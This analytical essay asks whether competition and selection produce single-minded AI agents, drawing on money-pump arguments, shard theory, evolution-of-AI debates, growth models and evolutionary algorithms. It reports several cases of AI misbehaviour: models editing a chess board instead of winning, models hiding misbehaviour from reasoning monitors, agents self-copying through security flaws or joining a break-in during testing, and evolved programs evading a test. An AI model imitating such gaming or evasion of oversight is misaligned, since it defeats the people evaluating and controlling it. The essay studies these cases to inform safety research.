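# What competition selects for in learned agents: evidence from population-based training, agent leagues and simulated economies

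## The claim that competition favors single-minded agents, and how to test it

A learned agent is a computer program that makes decisions in a way it acquired through training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Examples include programs trained to play video games, steer robots or carry out office tasks with a language model. Developers often train such agents against one another, or train many at once and copy the best. Companies then release the finished products into markets, where they compete again. Some writers on AI expect this competition to weed out agents with mixed or inconsistent motives and leave agents that pursue a single goal relentlessly.

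If this claim is right, that is bad for safety, because a single-minded agent would treat rules, promises and human objections as obstacles whenever they stood in the way of its goal. The claim is partly empirical, and we can check that part against the agents researchers have long bred, trained and ranked in competition.

### Reward, policy and selection

Most of these agents learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that gives a probability for each possible action. Training changes the network so that actions followed by high reward become more probable.

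The quantity that training tries to maximize is a weighted sum of present and future rewards, the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 all future rewards count equally, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only for reaching some object. With γ = 0, it may stand still forever, because it ignores how a step now affects reward later. An agent's horizon is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its choices. If an agent earns a constant reward R at every step forever, the discounted sum is R/(1 − γ), which is 10R for γ = 0.9 and 100R for γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the horizon roughly ten times as long.

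Reinforcement learning can improve a single agent, but selection needs a population. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes the best-known statement of the requirements for selection, given by Lewontin in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. All three conditions are easy to arrange in a computer. A researcher copies a network's weights (the numbers that fix its behavior), alters the copies at random, scores each one on a task and deletes the low scorers. An agent's score is its fitness, which need not match its internal reward, the reward from which it learns. For example, a researcher could reward trading agents for the profit on each trade but choose which ones to copy by their wealth at the end of a simulated year.

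*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an online introduction to theories of what selection produces, uses "selection" in a looser sense that covers a researcher keeping some agent designs and scrapping others, and a market in which some traders thrive and others go bankrupt. Bankruptcy removes bad strategies but doesn't build better ones from good ones, so the market example is incomplete unless somebody copies the survivors. Writers disagree about whether AI systems in the real economy already undergo natural selection in the full sense.

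### Why inconsistent agents should lose

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 30 units. A trader offers C in exchange for A plus 1 unit, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The agent then swaps C for B, and B for A, paying the trader 1 unit each time. It now holds A again and has 27 units. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle. After ten rounds, the agent has A and no money.

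Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic who pays a dean $20 to exchange one job contract for another, does so twice more, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among three Californian cities spends a lot of money on taxis.

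An agent whose choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes cannot fall into such a cycle. Decision theorists usually go further and describe the ideally consistent agent as a maximizer of expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. People in the AI debate call this agent a "coherent maximizer".

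*Agency and Coherence*, an online essay that its author labels as speculation, turns the money pump into an argument about evolution. It describes a population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes that change one situation into another. Some turn X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X, while others reach a useful situation by a wasteful route. The few whose reflexes never double back reach it more reliably, and if the situation helps them reproduce, their kind spreads. Selection for consistency then grows stronger, because consistent rivals can seek out inconsistent agents and drain their resources, whereas lifeless surroundings trap them only by chance. The essay concludes that training among competitors should push agents toward consistency harder than training in isolation does, which an experiment could test.

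How much the argument proves depends first on what the agent knows. If the agent with circular preferences knows all three offers in advance, it can reason backward from the last. It would trade B for A at the end, so taking B in the second trade would leave it with A and less money. It prefers C to that, so it takes C in the first trade and stops. Gustafsson grants that foresight defeats the standard pump, but constructs another that works even on an agent with foresight. The trader first offers to stop for a small fee, leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that too, it can swap A for C. The agent can predict that it would take C at the last stage, and therefore B at the stage before, since it prefers B to C. Its first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. It prefers the latter, so it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for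 free by refusing every offer.

That result concerns what could happen to an agent in some possible situation, which is enough for a theory of rationality. But evolution acts only on losses that agents actually suffer. An agent with a circular preference among three items loses nothing if nobody ever offers them in sequence, so selection does not act against the preference.

Consistency may also slow an agent down. A commenter on *Agency and Coherence* compares an agent that never errs and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that errs in 1% of its steps and takes 0.99 units. The faster agent's chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to n = 68, so it usually finishes first on tasks of that length or shorter. The commenter adds that this changes once there is a consistent rival that can exploit the errors, but such a rival has to evolve first.

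The mathematics is also disputed. Defenders of the argument often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility must follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off than an available alternative would. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist. Much of the dispute concerns agents with preference gaps, meaning that for some pairs of items they neither prefer one nor consider the two equally good. Critics of the essay reply that a trader can lead such an agent through a losing series of swaps, known as a money pump, precisely because the agent never objects. Gustafsson finds convincing money pumps for every basic axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, for which he offers only something close to one.

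Even if the argument succeeds completely, it doesn't show that competition favors relentless pursuit of one goal, because a utility function can have many terms. An agent that values profit, dislikes lying and places great weight on keeping its promises may still rank every outcome without cycles, and then no trader can money-pump it.

### Bundles of drives

Shard theory, a research program that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, offers a rival picture of trained agents. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that past reward has shaped and that become active in particular contexts. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led up to that moment, such as deciding to tell a joke. With enough repetition,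 this produces a drive toward friendship, called a shard, that is active in company and may be inactive at a desk. On this view, a trained agent consists of many shards that compete for control of its behavior, and it has no particular reason to reduce them to one goal.

One trained network fits the description fairly well. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. They then put the cheese elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes, each with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It sometimes went to one and sometimes to the other. The choice depended partly on distance, and the network was more likely to choose the cheese when it looked nearer. A simple statistical model using three measurements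 of each maze predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The team also found eleven channels inside the network that track the cheese, and could often send the network to a spot they chose by changing just one of 32,768 internal values.

So a competent agent can have two goals at once. But this network trained without rivals, in mazes where the cheese and the corner were so close together that the two goals almost never conflicted. Having both therefore did not hurt its performance. A proponent of the selection argument could fairly reply that the network kept both goals because nothing in its training selected against the mixture.

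Shard theorists themselves describe one way a mixture of drives could collapse. A drive that plans ahead can steer the agent away from situations that activate competing drives. For example, someone intent on staying healthy may take a route that avoids the sweet shop, so their craving for sweets goes unrewarded and fades. Over a long enough training run, the drives that plan could come to control the agent without any competition between agents.

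### Selection for subagents

Selection may also produce agents made of several goal-seeking parts. *Selection processes for subagents*, another speculative essay, lists five ways this might happen through training or evolution. One depends on time pressure. An animal that meets a predator must fight or flee before it can judge the predator's strength, so it may do best to prepare both responses in parallel and choose at the last moment. Another depends on variety in the environment. If the need for food is constant but predators come and go, separate mechanisms for finding food and avoiding predators may be easier to evolve than one all-purpose planner, and a harmful mutation in one leaves the other working. In a third, an agent that predicts its rivals by simulating them may come to act partly on those simulations. The essay proposes experiments, such as withholding a decisive fact from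 a network until its last layer, but reports no results.

Wentworth (2021) gives a more formal version in *Selection Theorems*. Once an agent has internal state, so that its choices can depend on its history, it can avoid dominated strategies without having a single utility function. It only has to never pass up a change that would serve one of several utility functions without hurting the others. For example, suppose a committee has one member who wants only apples and another who wants only bread, and it accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. It refuses to trade two apples for two loaves, and it also refuses to trade two loaves for two apples, or even for three. No single ranking of the piles explains these refusals, yet no series of trades can drain the committee's holdings, because every trade it accepts leaves both members at least as well off. Wentworth came to the idea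 through financial markets, which behave in much the same way.

This weakens an important step in the selection argument. If agents are eliminated by being exploited, a well-run committee is as safe as a maximizer with one goal, so competition does not favor one over the other.

### Four properties behind one word

Writers who call an agent "coherent" may mean any of four properties, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

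Skill is success at a task. Consistency means that choices fit one stable ranking and that no cycle of trades can exploit them. A trading program may price bonds better than all its rivals and still trade three currencies in a circle, losing a little money each time. If it earns enough on the bonds, it wins the competition and stays inconsistent. A very bad chess player who always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss is still fully consistent. Observers can also misjudge consistency. Someone who rides in a circle by taxi looks like the agent with circular preferences in Omohundro's example but may simply enjoy the ride, so a test of consistency has to fix in advance what counts as an outcome.

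An agent's horizon is independent of both its consistency and its skill. An agent with γ = 0 that always takes the larger immediate reward is perfectly consistent but completely short-sighted, and it may also be very skillful in a game where every move is rewarded immediately. Single-mindedness is the degree to which one goal overrides everything else, including rules of conduct. A forester who plants oaks for the next century but would not poison a neighbor's stream to make them grow faster has a long horizon and is not single-minded. A program can also be single-minded with a short horizon, if it grabs the nearest coin, ignores every rule about where it may walk, and never plans beyond the next step.

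The worry about relentless agents applies only to agents that combine, at a minimum, skill, a long horizon and single-mindedness. The money-pump argument bears directly only on consistency.

### What to ask of an experiment

Six questions settle how much a given study can tell about the claim.

1. What varied among the agents? If all of them had the same kind of motive and differed only in reaction speed, selection could not have favored one kind of motive over another.
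2. What did copies inherit? It may be the network's weights, the internal reward, the settings of the learning process, a written prompt or nothing at all. Agents that compete without inheritance can reveal who wins, but no trait builds up over generations.
3. What set fitness? A score that counts only victories gives no credit for honesty, and a score that subtracts points for broken rules may favor agents that keep them.
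4. Who chose the goal? When researchers reward every agent for winning the same game, the single goal is their own decision. Selection can then improve the pursuit of it, but cannot show that agents with one goal beat agents with several.
5. Did the researchers run a neutral control, with copying and mutation but no selection? Unequal reproduction proves little by itself: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, it leaves open whether the traits in question caused the difference or whether chance did, which biologists call drift. Mutation can also push a trait in one direction without any help. And where a control does point to selection, the trait may have spread only because it is tied to another one that raised fitness.
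6. Which of the four properties did the researchers measure? A rising win rate measures skill. To show that agents became more consistent, somebody has to offer them choices that could expose a cycle. To show that they became more single-minded, somebody has to put a second consideration in the way of the goal and see whether the agents still give it any weight.

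## Arguments and formal models of what selection favors

Predictions about what selection will do to AI systems differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what determines fitness and who decides which systems get copied. Formal models show how much the predictions depend on these assumptions.

### Natural selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarize his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine?*. Many different AI systems exist, some do better than others in a competitive economy, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection hold. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures that seek dominance. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when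 the recipient is a relative or will return the favor. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass humans at everything, so he expects the most ruthless systems to survive. This could happen quickly because software copies itself much faster than any organism.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, since breeding docile cattle meets them too. Following Godfrey-Smith, they treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the clearest biological cases, small random mutations pass from parents to offspring. AI engineers instead make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rival systems and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which humans decide which animals breed. Human Progress' *Will Humanity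 Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the example of dogs. Breeders have selected heavily against dogs that attack people but have bred some lines, such as pit bulls, for aggression toward other animals, so the result depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, like feral animals.

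In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher renewed the warning in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral, but they find the breeder scenario much less reassuring than the comparison with domestication suggests. A news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, gives their reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape control, whereas developers breed AI systems for intelligence, which helps a system deceive people and escape. Imperfect control over reproduction also selects most strongly for systems that can evade it,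 just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and its condensed PNAS version, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry replies with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected them for strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only output chess moves, so no amount of skill could help it escape. Agents with more freedom behave differently. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models that failed to beat a chess engine by normal play sometimes edited the board instead.

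Müller and colleagues also object that nobody controls the breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and later users may select for engagement, evasion of filters or skill at cyberattacks even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with different aims, which made the results more varied, and that a criminal who breeds an AI for attacks is still a breeder. That may be correct, but if the same behavior gets copied, the resulting agent is the same whether a criminal or an ecosystem selects it.

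The two sides also classify the same systems differently. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model rewrites a coding agent taken from an archive, and tests on coding tasks largely determine which agents produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see this as a step toward an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it a breeding program because humans chose the tests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until it has measurable thresholds.

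Boudry argues that deception lowers an AI system's fitness, because labs respond to it by retraining the model. But labs can select only against deception they notice. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalized models for misbehavior that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior and continued it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by outward behavior, and that such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already exploited security flaws in other computers to copy themselves without explicit prompting. This ability did not evolve, but it could allow an ecosystem to start.

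In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that breeders may not understand what goes on inside AI systems, but replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. However, dogs are poor at working out what their breeders want to see, and AI systems may be better at it.

Most of this dispute concerns selfishness, which differs from single-mindedness. The rabies virus, for example, spreads at its host's expense but has no goals. Boudry describes the goals of evolved creatures as bundles of drives, and contrasts them with the narrow, context-dependent targets of current AI systems. Even if AI systems evolved in the wild, the example of animals suggests they would end up with several strong drives, comparable to hunger, fear and care for young. They might be very dangerous without pursuing any one goal relentlessly.

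Neither side has experimental evidence on this point. Hendrycks's prediction depends on ruthless AI systems being copied more, while Boudry's depends on breeders wanting docile systems and being able to recognize them.

### Separating selection from mutation

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews an equation from 1972 by George Price that separates the two ways a trait can change from one generation to the next:

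change in average trait = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average change through mutation

Here z is the trait, f is an agent's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. A neutral control roughly estimates this term.

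Suppose half of a population is relentless, meaning it pursues its task at any cost, and the other half pursues the task within rules. Relentless agents leave an average of 1.2 copies each, and rule-followers leave 1.0. After copying, the relentless share rises from 50% to 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. If random changes then turn one in ten of the relentless copies into rule-followers and never do the reverse, the relentless share falls to 49.1%. This is lower than at the start, even though selection favored relentlessness.

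The equation holds for any trait, but it doesn't determine how many copies a relentless agent gets. That number depends on the environment, so predicting it requires a model of the environment.

### A task, a rule and a shared risk

Brennan and colleagues model agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it. All copies of one agent form a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses an action, and then the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that chose the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

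In the main example, the environment rewards the task action in a random 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%. The rewarded action is the same for every copy within a generation.

Let f be the share of the lineage that takes the task action. The lineage's size changes by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. These factors multiply over time, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms:

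G(f) = 0.8 ln(mf) + 0.2 ln(m(1 − f)) = ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), so f = 0.8. The lineage therefore grows fastest when it takes each action as often as the environment rewards it. Its growth rate is then ln m + 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about ln m − 0.50 per generation.

If m = 2 and each lineage starts with 1,000 copies, then after eight task generations and two conduct generations the 80/20 lineage has about 6,900 copies. A lineage that takes the task action 95% of the time has about 1,700. A lineage that always takes it has none, because it dies out in the first conduct generation, which on average is the fifth generation overall.

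The best policy for the lineage differs from the best policy for a single copy. A copy in the 80/20 lineage is rewarded only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A copy that always takes the task action is rewarded 80% of the time, but all such copies fail at the same time.

The result reverses if each copy faces an independent risk. Suppose every copy serves a different customer, and each customer has an 80% chance of rewarding the task action. In a large lineage whose copies always take the task action, almost exactly 80% of them succeed in every generation, so the lineage grows at ln m + ln 0.8, or about ln m − 0.22, and beats every mixture.

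| Share taking the task action | Chance that a copy chooses the rewarded action | Growth with shared risk | Growth with independent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | ln m − 0.69 | ln m − 0.69 |
| 80% | 68% | ln m − 0.50 | ln m − 0.39 |
| 95% | 77% | ln m − 0.64 | ln m − 0.26 |
| 100% | 80% | dies out | ln m − 0.22 |

Real deployments probably fall in between, because a platform that changes its rules affects every copy at once, while customers judge their own copies separately. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the risk is shared in half of all generations and independent in the rest, the best proportion of task actions is 88%. If the risk is shared in only one generation in ten, it rises to 97%.

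The advantage of a mixture also depends on how severe the penalty is. If a copy that wrongly takes the task action still leaves 10% of the usual number of copies, the best share for that action rises from 80% to 89%. If it leaves 20% or more, always taking the task action is best, even when the risk is fully shared. In the model, selection therefore preserves some regard for rules when violations are close to fatal and hit all copies together, but many real penalties are milder.

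Even under those conditions, agents can mix actions without having mixed motives, because selection in the model acts only on what they do. An agent that cared only about its number of descendants would also obey the rule 20% of the time, because that maximizes its lineage's growth. The copies do have to inherit the tendency to mix. If each copy repeated its parent's action, the first task generation would eliminate every copy that took the conduct action, and the next conduct generation would eliminate the rest.

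### The cost of a mismatch

Brennan and colleagues call the growth a lineage loses by not choosing the best mixture its growth regret. If the environment rewards the task action with probability p, subtracting G(f) from G(p) cancels ln m and leaves:

regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. It is zero when f = p, and infinite when a lineage never takes an action that the environment sometimes rewards. The lineage that takes the task action 95% of the time in the 80/20 environment has a regret of 0.14, so after 50 generations it is typically about one thousandth the size of the best lineage.

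The formula also covers absolute rules. If people never reward the task action in some situation, then p = 0 there, and the fastest-growing lineage never takes that action in that situation.

The opposite case is a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. There p = 1, so growth is ln m + ln f, and more task actions always mean faster growth. After 50 generations, a lineage that obeys the rule 10% of the time is about half a percent of the size of one that never obeys it. This is true whatever motives the designers gave the agents. This result is the paper's clearest support for the claim that competition favors single-mindedness, and it assumes that the scorer ignores conduct.

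Brennan and colleagues relate this to an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in a test, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The test's only measure of success was capturing a "flag" from a target program. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the incident does not show how the agents acquired their behavior. Outside investigators also found cases where agents refused or showed restraint.

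### Giving the agent a second goal

Designers might try to prevent this by giving the agent a second goal with a fixed weight. In the paper's version, the agent sees the task stakes u (how much completing the task is worth) and the conduct stakes v (how much the rule matters), and takes the task action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(au − bv)))

where a and b are fixed weights. If a is above zero, a large enough u pushes this probability toward 1, however important the rule is. The authors test this in a simulated environment with 144 situations, in 60 of which humans never reward the task action. With the weights that fit this environment best, an agent facing conduct stakes of 2.5 breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4. An agent can therefore have two goals and still act like a single-minded one when the prize is big enough. A researcher can test for this by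 keeping the rule and its stakes fixed while raising the value of the task.

An agent that learns from experience which action people reward in each situation avoids this problem, because its choice does not depend on how much the task is worth. In the simplest version, it takes the task action with probability (1 + k)/(2 + n), where n is how often it has met the situation and k is how often the environment rewarded the task action there. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded only following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time. But 100 further encounters in a sandbox that rewards only the task raise that probability to 50%. If an evaluator checks one decision per encounter, the agent is more likely than not to break the rule at least once in the first 12 sandbox encounters.

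The same formula can also describe selection without learning. If a population starts with many lineages, each with a fixed mixture, and those mixtures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection changes the population's average choice exactly as the counting rule does.

### What small neural networks did

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the 144-situation environment. Each network took the two stakes as input and output the probability of taking the task action. They trained some networks to predict which action the environment would reward and others with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. They trained each kind with and without replay, meaning repeated training on past experience.

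After 20,000 generations, only the prediction network with full replay came close to human reward frequencies, with a regret of 0.0011. Without replay, its regret was 0.13. The REINFORCE networks moved toward always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, because REINFORCE maximizes the expected reward of a single copy. Their regret was above 1.

The stakes test also covered situations where people never reward the task. The stakes never exceeded 3 during training, and within that range the REINFORCE networks always obeyed the rule. When the stakes rose to 6, these networks took the task action 83% of the time without replay and 69% with it. The prediction networks that received only the stakes as input took it 8 or 9% of the time. An agent trained by reinforcement can thus follow a rule perfectly at the stakes it saw in training and break it when the stakes are higher.

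Finally, the trained networks were moved to a sandbox. The prediction network without replay broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 encounters with each situation. With full replay, it broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 encounters. The REINFORCE network with full replay never started breaking the rule, while the one without replay always broke it after 10 encounters.

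These experiments involved no selection, because nobody copied the better networks or deleted the worse ones. They show that what a network learns to maximize, and how much past experience it trains on, can determine whether it keeps a rule. They did not test the prediction that selection favors a mixture, which is still supported only by the mathematics.

### Programs that design their successors

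Harris considers AI systems that write their own successors. Humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, while the program determines what those descendants are like. Because a program can make large, deliberate changes to its descendants, Harris treats evolution as movement along the branches of an endlessly growing tree, in which no program ever recurs.

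Fitness need not rise in this model, because each program might write only successors slightly worse than itself. A program's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at producing successful descendants of their own. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest reachable fitness if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

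Human utility and fitness may still differ. Suppose human evaluators score programs, and a program's score is its usefulness plus any points it gains by deceiving them. An honest program with a usefulness of 10 scores 10, while an equally useful one that gains 2 points through deception scores 12. Selection then favors deception as well as usefulness. This assumes that usefulness and the gains from deception add up. If deception made a program less useful, or if evaluators caught it and deducted points, the honest program could win.

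Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. That would make deception less useful. But a test that scores only task performance is the kind of sandbox in which Brennan and colleagues find that selection favors agents that ignore rules. To avoid both problems, a score must be hard to fake and also take conduct into account, which is often harder to measure objectively than task performance.

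### What markets select

Hendrycks's argument relies on competition between companies, and economists have long studied what such competition selects for. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets can produce firms that look rational even if nobody plans well. He imagined thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. After a while, everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. A firm likewise survives if it makes a profit, whether through calculation or luck. The profit doesn't have to be the largest possible, so a firm with other aims can survive unless competition is severe.

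According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with accurate beliefs take wealth from traders with inaccurate ones until the accurate traders own nearly everything. In 2006 Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this holds. One condition is that markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event.

Suppose it rains on 80% of days. One trader correctly believes this, while another puts the chance at 60%. Both save the same share of their wealth and split it between bets on rain and no rain according to their beliefs. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.8/0.6 on a rainy day and by 0.2/0.4 on a dry day. The average logarithmic gain is 0.8 ln(4/3) + 0.2 ln(1/2), or about 0.092 per day. This is again a KL divergence, between the true probabilities and the mistaken trader's beliefs. If the two start with equal wealth and it rains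 on 80 of the first 100 days, the accurate trader ends up about 9,400 times as rich as the other.

Saving rates also affect which trader ends up with the most wealth. Suppose the accurate trader keeps 90% of its wealth each day and spends the rest, while the mistaken one keeps 99%. By saving more, the mistaken trader gains ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.095, in log wealth per day relative to the accurate one. That slightly outweighs its losses from bad bets, so in the long run it owns nearly everything. Complete markets therefore select for patience, and so for a long horizon, as well as for accuracy.

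When markets are incomplete, traders with accurate beliefs can end up poorer than equally patient traders with mistaken ones. Suppose traders can lend money to one another but cannot bet on the weather. One wrongly expects a severe drought and saves heavily, while another judges the risk correctly and saves less. The mistaken trader may grow richer by saving more, and the accurate one cannot profit from the mistake by betting against it.

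Blume and Easley assume from the start that every trader maximizes expected utility, so their result cannot show that markets make agents coherent. It more clearly implies that markets favor single-mindedness, because selection in their model works against any spending that brings no financial return. If a trader gives away 5% of its wealth each day, its daily log growth rate falls by about 0.051, and it eventually loses almost all of its share of wealth to an otherwise identical trader who gives nothing. Keeping a promise might bring a financial return if customers prefer honest traders.

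Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed in 1993 that a market's good performance is weak evidence that its traders are skilled. They simulated a double auction, in which buyers and sellers continually post offers, with programs that chose their prices at random but could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders.

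To see why, suppose one buyer values an item at 10 and another at 6, while one seller's cost is 3 and another's is 8. The largest possible gain is 7, when the first buyer trades with the first seller. If the second buyer instead trades with the first seller, and the first buyer with the second seller, the total gain is still 5. The ban on losses prevents harmful trades, and buyers who value the item more tend to bid higher, so they often trade first.

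These programs had no goals, plans or memory, and nobody selected among them. The ban on losses also protected them from exploitation by a money pump, even though their choices followed no ranking. An efficient market of AI agents would therefore not show that the agents are coherent or single-minded.

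## Evolutionary algorithms: what drives evolve when only fitness is scored

The models above predict what selection should favor under given assumptions. An evolutionary algorithm carries out selection by repeatedly scoring, copying and mutating a population. Whoever runs it chooses the scoring rule but doesn't have to specify how a good solution works or what an agent should value along the way.

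### Breeding a decision rule

*The Janus face of Darwinian competition* (Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, 2015) simulates a population of 1,024 agents. Each agent holds an urn whose average payoff it knows and can draw samples from another urn whose average it doesn't know. After every sample, it keeps its own urn, takes the other one, or draws again. The agent's genome consists of twenty numbers that set the probabilities of these actions, depending on how many samples it has drawn and how far their average lies from the known payoff.

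An agent's fitness is the payoff it collects. After every round, new copies replace 1% of the population, and an agent with twice the payoff has twice the chance of being copied. Each of the twenty numbers in a copy then has a 1% chance of changing by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, so about 18% of copies differ from their parent. Each run lasted 500,000 rounds, and there were 100 runs for each of three levels of competition.

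Under indirect competition, each agent chose alone and competed only through how many copies of itself it left. Under direct competition, two agents sampled the same third urn, and the game ended as soon as either decided. Under extreme competition, each agent sampled its opponent's urn and could seize it, leaving the opponent with the urn the agent had abandoned.

Agents that evolved under indirect competition sampled patiently, and drew more samples when the urn's payoffs varied more. They earned 3.12 on average, where random choice earns 2.5 and perfect choice 3.33. Agents under direct competition sampled less and adjusted less to the variation, but still earned 3.01 out of a possible 3.125. Under extreme competition, agents always decided after one sample, however unreliable it was, and earned 2.49.

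The rules of the game nearly guarantee that last payoff, so it doesn't show a collapse in skill. Two agents divide two urns between them, so a strategy playing against itself must average close to 2.5, however wisely it chooses. The sample counts are better evidence, as are the games in which Hintze and colleagues matched the evolved agents against randomly generated ones. Agents from the extreme condition chose no better than their random opponents. Further sampling was too risky for them because a rival could take the better urn first.

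Stronger competition does not always produce more capable agents. In this experiment it favored haste over care, roughly the opposite of the patient planning that the selection argument predicts. But these agents had no internal reward and only one kind of decision to make. The experiment measured their skill and speed, so it is not evidence about what evolved agents would value.

### Exploiting the score

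Evolved programs often raise their score in ways that nobody intended. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) notes that competition in artificial evolution has produced surprising innovations that exploit badly specified goals or errors in the simulated environment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of first-hand accounts.

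Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which moved them quickly for as long as the test lasted. In another experiment, programs competed at a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program won by playing very distant squares. Its opponents tried to represent a board large enough to include them, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

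Charles Ofria's case bears more directly on whether a breeder can control what evolves. Ofria studied programs that copy themselves, and wanted to block mutations that made them copy faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds rose anyway, because programs had evolved that didn't copy themselves when they received the test's distinctive inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that copied faster only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed the test.

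Selection can create behavior that looks like single-minded cheating in programs too simple to have a goal. A tower that falls over doesn't weigh speed against anything else, and Ofria's programs had no model of an examiner to deceive. The score counted only certain outcomes, and mutation eventually produced an easy way to achieve them.

Today's evolved coding agents are far more capable, and their developers have seen similar behavior. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025), the system mentioned earlier in which a language model rewrites coding agents. Its archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a mediocre agent sometimes has excellent descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises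 in several languages.

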